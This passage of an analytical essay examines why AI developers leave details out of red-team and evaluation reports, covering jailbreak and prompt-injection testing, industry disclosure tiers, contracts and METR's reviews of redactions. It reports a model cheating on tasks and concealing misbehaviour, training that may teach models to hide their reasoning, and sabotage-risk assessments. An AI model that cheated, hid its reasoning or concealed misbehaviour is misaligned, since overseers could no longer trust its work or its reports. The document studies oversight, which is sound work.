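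| Review and feedback | 1.10 | 16 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 | 11 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 2 |
| Integrity (selection, pay, conflicts of interest) | 0.15 | 8 |

Reports tend to include the features that many frameworks ask for and mostly omit evaluators' access, which almost no framework asks for. Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' resources, such as their level of access, computing power or time. This pattern would fit the lack of a standard format being the main problem. But companies' willingness to disclose could also have shaped the frameworks. Six of the 21 frameworks are companies' own policies, and the writers of the others may have asked only for what companies were already willing to give.

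Integrity doesn't fit the pattern, because eight frameworks recommend reporting it, yet it has the lowest score of all. Only three reports included any information about how the organization chose its evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those mostly described the people in human comparison groups. None of the seven reports from outside evaluators scored a point. A developer's fear of looking bad can't fully account for that, since the developer did not write those reports. Confidentiality terms might help explain it, as might the evaluators' own reluctance to discuss who pays them.

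Reports from a single company also varied. Four Google DeepMind documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, in order of release. A fixed company policy on secrecy or legal risk would tend to produce more even scores, unless the company thought the models differed greatly in sensitivity. It seems more likely that separate teams each decided what to include.

Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten people who design, write or study evaluations. One of them, who had both developed evaluations and written reports on them, said that reports leave out details about the evaluators because time is short or because their writers believe the technical description is enough to show the quality of the work. The interviewee also said that resources, including time, are hard to measure when the situation is chaotic. By this one person's account, a report may omit the hours spent because nobody recorded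 them or because nobody thought them worth including.

### What red teamers were told to do

The most direct evidence on red teaming concerns the instructions testers receive. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works, 38 using human testers and 190 using automated attacks. Some authors printed their instructions in full in an appendix or code repository, others withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

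The same field can therefore be missing from two reports, with the reason stated in only one. Most of the 228 works are research papers about methods of attack, so they are not a sample of system cards. The researchers who write these papers want others to be able to repeat their work, and developers writing about their own products have less reason to be so forthcoming.

In their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues identify thirteen ways in which instructions and exercises vary, including the time allowed (thirty minutes to two weeks) and whether testers look for one named risk or anything harmful. A developer could describe an exercise in these terms without publishing any attacks. Fear of misuse is therefore a good reason to withhold the exact wording, but not to omit the whole description.

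The researchers then tested how much the instructions matter. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the testing firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model produced and automatically refined 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran each one against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Of these, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

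Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the original instructions included worked examples of harmful behaviour and 14.4% of the time when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm explicitly (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). The level of detail mattered more for some models than for others. Against a compressed version of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions specified physical harm in general, but only 5.3% did when they specified step-by-step directions for making ricin, probably because the model detected the request and refused.

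A developer could therefore report a success rate of 5% or 14% for the same model and the same broad kind of harm, depending on a few words in its instructions to testers that readers never see. Readers can't compare two developers' success rates without knowing what each told its testers to do. Feffer and colleagues go further and conclude that a success rate without its instructions is "uninterpretable". That is a little strong, because the results for examples and definitions rest on only five original sets of instructions, which differ in other ways too, and the attackers were language models, which may be more sensitive to wording than people are.

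### A current system card

Some of this reporting has since become more detailed, at least for automated tests. The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers several of the recommended fields. OpenAI reports that it tested the model without the additional safeguards that protect the public product, and it gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of attacks. It also reports that other AI models wrote the attacks. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the model could not simply have learned to resist that attacker's style.

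In a second test, the attacker could adjust its approach over several turns of conversation. OpenAI reports the results by the number of attempts the attacker had, and counts the model as successful only if it resisted every one. The number of attempts is important to report. For example, the card's section on prompt injection (hiding malicious instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page) gives an average success rate for the defence of 99.79%. If every attempt had the same independent 0.21% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 88% of the time.

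GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. If OpenAI can report which safeguards were off, how uncertain the results were and what kind of attacker it used when testing such a model, other developers can't convincingly cite information hazards or competitive secrecy as reasons to omit the same facts. Both are still good reasons to withhold the attacks themselves.

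This is too little evidence to infer that red-team reports in general have improved. The o3 card lacked confidence intervals for a virology benchmark, which is a different kind of test, and Anthropic and Google may have changed their reporting more or less than OpenAI has. Automated attacks are also easier to report on, because software records every attempt and the counts and confidence intervals take almost no effort to produce. When people do the testing, someone has to write down how long they spent and what they tried. OpenAI also used results from human red teaming for Astra, and a failure to keep records is most likely to leave gaps in the reporting of those results.

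OpenAI also revised the card after publishing it on September 3. On September 9 it explained which alignment tests it had built after training the model and said more about their limits. On September 22 it corrected some scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. A rushed launch could explain both changes, though questions from readers could also have prompted the September 9 additions.

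### Tests that may never have happened

These counts don't show whether a developer did the testing. Nine of the 13 companies in the transparency index did not publish risk tests at release. Some may have tested thoroughly and kept the results private, some may have published them later, as Google seems to have done, and some may not have tested at all. These very different failings all get the same score. Telling them apart would require the company's internal records or an account from someone who took part.

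The counts are only slightly better evidence of motive. They can weaken an explanation. For example, a competitor published the same detail about the virology test without apparent harm, which makes hazards and secrecy less convincing as reasons for leaving it out. But the counts can't show what the people who wrote a particular card were thinking.

Some scoring systems now reward developers for explaining a gap. Wan and colleagues generally award the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company says so clearly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for people who write evaluation reports, includes the question of whether all the fields are "populated, or if not, explained". A developer could still give a respectable reason instead of the real one, but outsiders would have a claim to check. A journalist could ask the testing firm whether its contract really forbids publication,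 and a government institute could ask to see the passage that the developer called too dangerous to publish.

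## What developers say when they explain or are interviewed

Only the people who write and approve system cards know why they left something out. Some developers have given reasons in public, mostly competition and safety. A few employees have talked to researchers anonymously, and they mention fear of embarrassment more readily. Either kind of account may be true, but it needs checking against what the speaker stood to gain by giving it.

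### Reasons given in print

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld details of how it had built the model, including its size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, and the construction of the training data. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons. OpenAI did not give these reasons for leaving anything out of its account of red teaming, so they apply to red-team reports only by analogy.

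OpenAI gave both reasons, competition and safety, for the whole list, so readers can't tell which one applied to which item. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's *OpenAI* (2024), a page of scores for GPT-4, quotes OpenAI's sentence to explain why the company got no point for disclosing the size of its training data. The index would have accepted a figure as rough as "4 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Such a rough number seems unlikely to help a criminal, though a rival might learn something from it. The same two reasons would be plausible for leaving elicitation methods out of a red-team report, but much less so for leaving out the number of testers.

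Outside experts accept both reasons within limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but adds that this makes their models harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study. Lee says developers limit the release of red-team data because they fear helping attackers.

In 2022, Anthropic released its full dataset of crowd workers' attacks on its models. Its researchers wrote that most organizations that do red teaming have strong incentives not to share their findings, because the data contain offensive material and may reveal embarrassing or sensitive details about the system. They also listed arguments for and against the release. The arguments against included the risk that someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model or find weaknesses in products already in use.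 The researchers also noted that the text might upset readers or contain personal information, and that critics could pick out the nastiest examples and cause the company bad press.

But the researchers hoped that releasing the data would encourage openness about failures and let others build safety tools from it. Crowd workers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold, so many researchers could not afford to create such a dataset. Anthropic also had no public chatbot at the time, so it had less to lose than a company whose customers were already using the model being tested.

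This is direct evidence about red teaming, and it lists information hazards and reputation together. But Anthropic published its data despite worrying about bad press, so the worry was easy to admit. A company that withheld its data for the same reason would have had to admit to hiding something. Companies that publish may therefore be more open about this motive than companies that withhold data because of it.

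The researchers also complained that they had no shared norms to follow. They consulted academic experts and people from three companies that were using language models, who on balance favoured the release. The researchers still felt that they had made the decision in a vacuum, and they wanted a neutral forum where developers could discuss such questions.

Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, a submission to the UK government, mentions the company's support for the red-teaming commitments that the White House announced in July 2023, two outside evaluations of its models, and its published research on red teaming. A company addressing a possible regulator has good reason to list what it has done and little reason to dwell on what it left out. Such a submission is therefore a useful record of activity but weak evidence about why companies leave information out.

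### The industry's own tiers

General appeals to safety are hard to check, because almost any detail might conceivably help someone do harm. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made them more specific in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. After discussions with experts, the Forum sorted the details of biological safety tests into three tiers by who should see them. The tiers cover red teaming, benchmarks and "uplift studies", which measure how much an AI model helps people with a task.

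Anyone may see the details in the first tier. The second is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. The third is private, usually limited to the developer and sometimes the evaluator or a national security agency. As a precaution, the Forum intends details to move to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing them is safe. It considers information hazards and also attention hazards, which arise when a report draws notice to a possible misuse, even if it gives no useful instructions.

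The table sorts several commonly missing fields into these tiers, along with the working attacks that developers most want to protect.

| Field | Tier | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison scores | Public | The Forum thinks these are unlikely to add to the risk |
| Testers' expertise and experience with the model | Public | Some groups may give only a general description, depending on the results |
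| One example question from a benchmark | Public | With any hazardous parts removed |
| Statistical uncertainty | Public, by implication | Reports should explain how they calculated their results and mention concerns about statistical power |
| Elicitation methods | Trusted networks | The hours spent and the general approach may be suitable for the public |
| How to exploit a particular weakness in a particular model | Private | Wider sharing is possible after a repair or a set period, such as 12 months |

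Reed and colleagues examined three cards from spring 2025 and found that human scores, a measure of uncertainty and an example question were each missing from at least one. The Forum, the developers' own industry body, puts all three items in the public tier of its precautionary scheme. None of the cards gave full elicitation details either. Those are the only one of the four fields that the scheme supports withholding, and it doesn't necessarily support withholding the number of hours spent on elicitation.

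Even for elicitation, the Forum did not conclude that publication was clearly dangerous. It notes that many experts wanted these details public, but there was too little agreement to put them in the first tier. The scheme also has no entry for how a developer chose its testers, what it paid them or whether they had conflicts of interest. These details would be hard to call hazardous, yet they are missing from most of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues studied.

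The comparison is a little unfair to the three cards because they came out soon after the Forum's brief, which the Forum called preliminary, and members had not promised to publish everything in the public tier. Still, the brief shows that the industry had considered these items and thought them generally safe to share. A member that now omits human scores can't convincingly blame information hazards unless it explains what was unusual about its test.

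The Forum justifies its tiers mainly by the risk of misuse, but they also allow for commercial interests. Evaluators may keep detailed methods within trusted networks if the methods involve a "proprietary" benchmark, and the Forum lists "proprietary concerns" among the reasons to keep biological training data private. The same omission could therefore follow the safety scheme and protect a developer's trade secrets.

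Another difficulty is that the results can change the tier. The Forum says this is true for eight of its 18 categories, including the high-level findings and the model's identity. If researchers find that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, they may publish little more than its overall risk level. Some experts told the Forum that developers should give more detail than usual when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

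There is a good safety argument for publishing less detail about alarming results than about reassuring ones, but a developer that cared only about its image would do the same. A fixed rule, such as always publishing testers' hours and the number of attempts but never publishing working attacks, would avoid this imbalance.

Sharing details in confidence addresses some motives for withholding them better than others. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) considered models that companies use for their own research and engineering. They are outside researchers, so their account of companies' worries is an informed guess. They propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. They think this would remove most of the danger to intellectual property, but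 they are less confident that it would remove worries about reputation, because the regulator or third party might be troubled by what it learned.

A developer that refused to show its red-team results even to a trusted evaluator might therefore be afraid of the evaluator's opinion of them.

### A count of social-impact reporting

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, combined interviews with a much larger count of what developers report. Their subject was social impact, and they excluded evaluations in areas such as biosecurity. They looked for information about seven topics:

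- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech and targeted violence
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Sensitive content is the closest of these topics to red teaming. Carbon emissions and moderators' pay have little to do with attacks on a model, so most of the findings are relevant here only as evidence of how companies decide what to publish.

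The researchers collected 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 sources published later, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. For each topic, a source scored 0 if it reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for bias", 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Developers' reports on their own models averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. In a statistical model that adjusted for factors such as the year and the type of organization, the odds of a higher score were roughly 9 to 106 times lower for developers, depending on the topic.

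Part of this gap comes from how the researchers collected their material. They found most outside studies by searching for each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so nearly every study had something to report on its topic. A developer's report, by contrast, scored 0 on any of the seven topics it didn't mention. The comparison shows that outsiders can do detailed evaluations, but not that a typical outside researcher is more than three times as thorough as a typical developer.

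The average of 0.77 also seems to include some reports that developers published after release. At release, companies and non-profit groups both averaged 0.56, while universities averaged 0.77. If commercial secrecy or fear for the company's image were the main cause of the gaps, non-profit groups should have scored higher than companies. They did report more about environmental impact, but their overall average was the same. A lack of staff or of good tests for some topics could explain this.

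Changes over time are more informative about motive than the averages. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Those figures cover four and eleven models, respectively, but the researchers also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, described bias testing in detail for its OPT model and the first two LLaMA models, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

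A company that has reported a figure for one model can't easily claim not to know how to measure it for the next. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers made some of these topics a lower priority as their incentives changed. Developers rarely reported on privacy or moderation work at any time, and Reuel and colleagues attribute this more to missing methods. Only about 15 of the 186 developer reports gave any information about moderation work.

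The decline in environmental reporting could also have a commercial cause. Estimating emissions requires knowing what hardware a company used and for how long, and OpenAI withheld that information about GPT-4. A company might therefore stop publishing its emissions to hide the scale of its training from rivals, to avoid criticism of its energy use, or both.

### What people said anonymously

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people for 45 to 90 minutes each to learn more about the causes. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil-society organization. The researchers didn't name them or their employers. The table lists the main reasons the interviewees gave and the stage at which each would leave a gap in a report.

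| Reason | Who gave it | What the person said | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product adoption and regulation | A company employee who works on model design | Evaluations happen only if they help adoption, affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us" | The company may not run the test |
| Political climate | The same employee | Bias is not a priority at present and is "something we downplay" | The company may test less or publish less |
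| Image | A company employee who develops evaluations | Companies fear looking bad on the environment, so they report nothing | The company does not publish |
| Missing methods | A company employee who evaluates models | Most of the topics lack meaningful evaluations, and new ones take a very long time to design | Nobody can run a good test |
| Staffing | A non-profit employee who works on evaluations and governance | There are too few researchers to do the work | The organization does not run the test |

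Most of these reasons explain why a company never ran a test. Only concern about its image, and perhaps politics, would lead it to withhold a result it already had. This distinction matters for red teaming because leading developers do a good deal of it, and the question is often why their reports give so few details. A lack of methods is also a weaker explanation for those missing details, because recording how many people attacked a model and for how long doesn't require a new kind of study, as measuring the model's effect on moderators' welfare may.

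One of the university researchers said that companies focus on toxic output because it fits their existing ideas of corporate risk and could damage their reputation. The employee who works on model design said that such content gets "very intensive evaluation, especially at places like OpenAI and Anthropic". Concern for reputation can therefore lead a company to test more, even if it also gives the company a reason to withhold the results.

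In the same study, OpenAI's reports averaged 1.29 for sensitive content and Anthropic's averaged 1.33. These scores are closer to a vague mention than to a concrete result. If the employee was right about the intensity of the testing, both companies probably knew a good deal more than they published. But the employee's phrase "places like" sounds like an outsider's description, and the scores are averages across models released over several years.

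The interviews have other limits. The researchers recruited people through their own professional contacts and then through recommendations, so the ten interviewees are not a representative sample of AI developers. Five company employees would be too few to represent the industry however they were recruited. The interviewers planned to show people charts of the decline in reporting before asking why it had happened. Their written question about barriers also gave examples, including time, legal risk, damage to reputation and lack of resources, which may have prompted interviewees to mention image or staffing.

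Competitive secrecy and information hazards were not among those examples, so we can't infer much from how little they appear in the published quotations. Information hazards also have little bearing on most of the seven topics. For example, someone asked why a company doesn't publish its emissions is unlikely to cite them.

The employee who talked about the environment said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything", which could be first-hand knowledge or a general impression of the industry. The remark from the employee who said "we downplay" bias deserves more weight because that person was describing their own side. Neither employee described a specific case of someone removing a result from a report.

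A larger set of interviews is about red teaming itself, though not mainly about why developers withhold results. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events to study how people have adapted the practice to generative AI. They describe most exercises as following the same four steps, in which organizers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence so that developers can reduce the problems and test future models.

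These four steps don't include publication, so a team could finish them all, hand its findings to the engineers and reasonably think its work was done. Someone would then have to reconstruct the testers' hours and methods for the system card, perhaps from poor notes. This is an inference from how Singh and colleagues describe the practice, but it fits what one evaluator told Staufer and colleagues about the difficulty of measuring resources.

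Singh and colleagues also found disagreement about what counts as bad behaviour by a model and who should decide. Even the word "attack" can mean either an attempt by someone with malicious aims or any test under unusual conditions, including a test for bias or factual errors. A developer can't report the share of attacks that succeeded until its testers agree on what counts as an attack and what counts as success. If they never agreed, the figure may be missing more because the exercise was confused than because the developer decided to conceal it.

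### A comparison from corporate finance

Researchers have questioned far more people about voluntary disclosure in corporate finance. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 in depth about what drives companies' reported earnings and their decisions about what else to tell investors. The executives said they disclose information voluntarily to reduce investors' uncertainty and raise the share price, but try to avoid setting a precedent that would be difficult to maintain.

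Developers may also leave information out of red-team reports to avoid setting a precedent, which is not among the seven usual explanations. Suppose a developer repeats every attack ten times for one model and publishes the spread of results. If the next model's card gives only a single figure, readers may suspect that the new results were worse, even if the team just had less time. A cautious manager might foresee this and leave the spread out of the first card too. The omission would look like the result of a tight schedule, even though the developer had plenty of time when it made the decision.

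This motive should affect details that are expensive to produce again, such as human comparison groups and repeated runs. It doesn't explain well why developers omit the number of testers, which takes almost no effort to report each time. The declines in environmental and bias reporting also suggest that some AI developers have not felt bound by precedent. They may have expected few readers to notice, or they may have regretted starting to report this information.

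The companies in the survey report earnings on a regular timetable under detailed accounting rules, and investors react quickly to the figures. AI developers have no comparable rules for system cards, whose readers include customers and safety researchers as well as investors. The survey therefore shows that people who make similar decisions elsewhere take precedent seriously, but not how often it influences red-team reports.

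The survey also shows that executives will admit to unflattering behaviour. Graham and colleagues found that 78% of the sample acknowledged sacrificing long-term value to make earnings look smoother, an admission few chief financial officers would volunteer to their own shareholders. A similar survey of the people who draft and approve system cards would be more useful than another handful of interviews, particularly if its questions covered specific fields and weren't leading.

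### How far to believe the reasons

A company loses little by citing competition or safety as its reason for leaving information out. Citing competition implies that it has technology worth protecting, and citing safety implies that it takes misuse seriously. Admitting that a result would look bad has no such advantage. Public statements would therefore mention competition and safety more often than embarrassment even if all three were equally common reasons in practice. How often developers cite a reason publicly is thus a poor guide to its importance. The reasons they cite may still be true, since a developer with a real hazard to worry about would mention it too.

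Anonymous interviewees risk much less by giving an embarrassing answer, but they can still be biased. Several of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed design or run evaluations professionally, which gives them a reason to think that their work deserves more staff and that managers neglect it. They also may not have been present when lawyers or executives approved a report. Their remarks, especially alongside what Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022, make concern for reputation a credible explanation for some omissions, but they can't show how common such omissions are.

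Public and anonymous accounts agree most closely about the lack of shared methods and standards. Anthropic's researchers wanted common norms for releasing red-team findings. Three years later, a non-profit interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that better reporting needed agreement on standards across the field, and probably legislation. Agreement between people in such different positions gives this explanation some support. But people may offer it readily, publicly or anonymously, because it lets them avoid blaming anyone in particular.

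For biological tests, the lack of an agreed standard is no longer a sufficient reason for Forum members to leave out human results and testers' expertise. Since March 2025, written guidance from their own industry body has recommended publishing both.

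## What outside testers may publish

Outside testers could fill many of the gaps in system cards. They know how long they worked, what access they had and what they found, and they usually have less reason than the developer to make a model look safe. But they can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them, and the developer usually sets conditions on what they may publish.

### How a developer arranges an outside test

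OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work on its models. Independent organizations run their own tests for risks such as cyberattacks, reviewers comment on OpenAI's methods, and subject experts try the model on realistic tasks from their fields. OpenAI treats red teaming, which it defines as detailed stress-testing of safeguards, separately, so its red teamers may work under different terms.

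Red teamers may also have less power to negotiate than organizations that run standardized tests. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on a blog about the companies' safety practices, outside red teaming generally means that several experts each spend about ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. An organization that runs standardized tests may have spent 10,000 hours developing them, which gives it something to bargain with, while an expert hired for ten hours will probably sign whatever contract the company sends.

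OpenAI gives outside organizations early versions of a model, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and lets some of them read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Across the industry, testers get anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 working days, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with so little time may have no repeated runs to report, even if their contract allows them to publish such results.

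OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access and free model use. Even an unpaid tester therefore needs the developer's goodwill to test the next model.

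Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually give outside testers access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the testers' work. Public information about a model rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit group concerned with AI risk, one company replied that it had used outside evaluators but preferred not to name them, and it did not mention a contract.

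### Confidentiality and approval

Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, a tester may publish research based on its work if the use is non-commercial, the research discloses no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. A tester who has removed every confidential fact still needs that approval, because it covers the whole text, including the tester's opinions. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit it to those grounds.

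The broad definition of confidential information includes the tester's own results, anything produced by a non-public model, and the terms of the contract. A model counts as non-public if the version tested is still unreleased on the planned publication date, so this restriction can end when that version is released. But red teamers often need a version with its safeguards removed, and if the public never gets that version, its results would stay confidential. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

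The secrecy of the contract terms may help explain why outside evaluators left contracts and conflicts of interest out of the reports that Staufer and colleagues examined. A tester bound by a clause like OpenAI's would need permission to publish its fee. This is fairly good evidence for the NDA explanation, although those evaluators may have signed different contracts. METR now says publicly that it takes no payment and works under NDAs, so at least some testers can disclose the basic facts.

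METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to both the final model and a version without guardrails, as well as raw chains of thought and the company's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or their tone.

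METR published unflattering findings about GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested with the same software, and it noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. A communications team normally looks after a company's image, so its involvement could have let reputational concerns influence the text, but METR's account gives no sign that this happened.

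METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had attached the same notice about approval to its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Reports published under these terms seem to lose detail. Lucas Sato of METR has listed redactions from its report on GPT-5, including details of a checklist of assumptions that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato says that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, but they left readers with fewer extracts for checking METR's interpretation of the model's reasoning.

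### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR tried an arrangement without a right of approval. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. That question is broader than most red teaming addresses, though METR also drew on a red-team exercise at Anthropic.

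METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. It notified each company by sending a draft a week before publication, and made small corrections and additions in response to comments. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements, so the companies did not simply impose their usual contracts.

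The companies could still redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says a number of interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. It does not give the companies' reasons for removing them, so it is unclear whether the motive was secrecy, safety or embarrassment.

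METR also chose to leave out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says that its work depends on good relationships with them, and that this affected which redactions it challenged. Waiving an NDA would not stop testers from leaving things out for fear of losing access to the next model.

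Any company could also have left the project silently before approving the release of its information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth dropped out. As in Dye's model, that doubt could help a company hide bad news. A public list of the companies that had started the process would have removed the doubt.

### Independent judgments of redactions

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in letting an outsider compare its published text with the original. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might, on their own initiative, do something that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted text and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. This was a rare direct test of whether a developer's stated reasons for leaving something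 out are true, although the report's subject was not red teaming.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by how much they covered, whether the stated reasons were true, how they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and how much they mattered to any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. The removed passages described how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models, how the models differed, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it removed them because of misuse risk and commercial sensitivity. METR agreed that the passages fitted those reasons and that competitors could plausibly have benefited from them.

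Only two redacted items mattered to METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought the redactions were appropriate but asked Anthropic to summarize the redacted material. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had shared this information with METR, so readers at least knew it existed.

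Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6, marking each of five redactions with a footnote. It attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) broadly accepted these labels, but noted that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and that the safety redaction also protected the company's operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm.

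These reviews are better evidence for competitive secrecy than a company's own statement, because someone outside the company read the passages and agreed that they were commercially sensitive. But they support that explanation only for training methods and the scale of models. None of the redactions METR described concerned the number of red teamers, their hours or their access, so the reviews don't show that secrecy is why companies leave those details out of system cards.

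The reviews also cover only material that was removed from a draft. METR asked more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report and did not assess whether Anthropic should have published each of the answers. Some of the answers were important. Anthropic disclosed privately that an automated check had failed to run on 4% of its training environments, and that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems. METR published both facts in its own review with Anthropic's permission.

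In the 2025 review, Anthropic first answered a question from METR by saying that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had not known this earlier, it seems because its checking was incomplete, and nobody could have found the gap by inspecting redactions.

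A third case shows that an outside reviewer can publish serious criticism even when the developer could stop it. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but only because of outside evidence, and called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. On the most important survey question, the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%". METR also disclosed that one of the 16 had never directly answered that question, although Anthropic had written that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

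Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of automated research and of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It redacted nothing from the first, and from the second it removed only some details about the models' scale and training, which METR handled by rewording one minor point. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that the reviews were under way, so a veto would have been noticeable, unlike a silent withdrawal from the Frontier Risk Report.

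Still, METR is a single evaluator that wants to keep working with the companies, and it assessed redactions from only one developer, which volunteered for the test. A developer with weaker reasons for its redactions would be less likely to volunteer.

### Narrower rights over the text

METR wants companies to give up the general veto and keep only the right to redact. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for evaluators who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. The company would see each report before publication and could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. The evaluator would control the rest of the text and state whether any redaction was material to the conclusions.

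The table compares this proposal with arrangements that METR has already used.

| Work | Developer's control over the text | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval of the published account | No change to conclusions or tone |
| 2025 sabotage review | Review before publication under an NDA | No changes, but METR could not publish Anthropic's checklist answers |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review | Redaction and a general veto | One minor point reworded |
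| Review of automated research risks | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report | Redaction of the company's own non-public information, with no right of approval | Several supporting details removed, not all of them marked |
| Proposed embedded assessments | Redaction of narrowly defined sensitive information | Evaluator would report any material redaction |

METR reports more removals from the one published work that no company could veto than from any other. That report drew on private information from four companies, so there was more to remove, and the comparison is far from controlled. But it suggests that testers lose more detail to confidentiality than to companies' approval rights. If a developer gave up its veto but kept a broad definition of confidential information, readers might see little difference.

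In the Frontier Risk Report, METR attests that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This helps readers who trust METR's judgment, but not researchers who want to repeat the test or who would have weighed the evidence differently. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to company boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public, so that more than one party could check whether the evaluator's judgment was reasonable.

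### NDAs as a cause or a means

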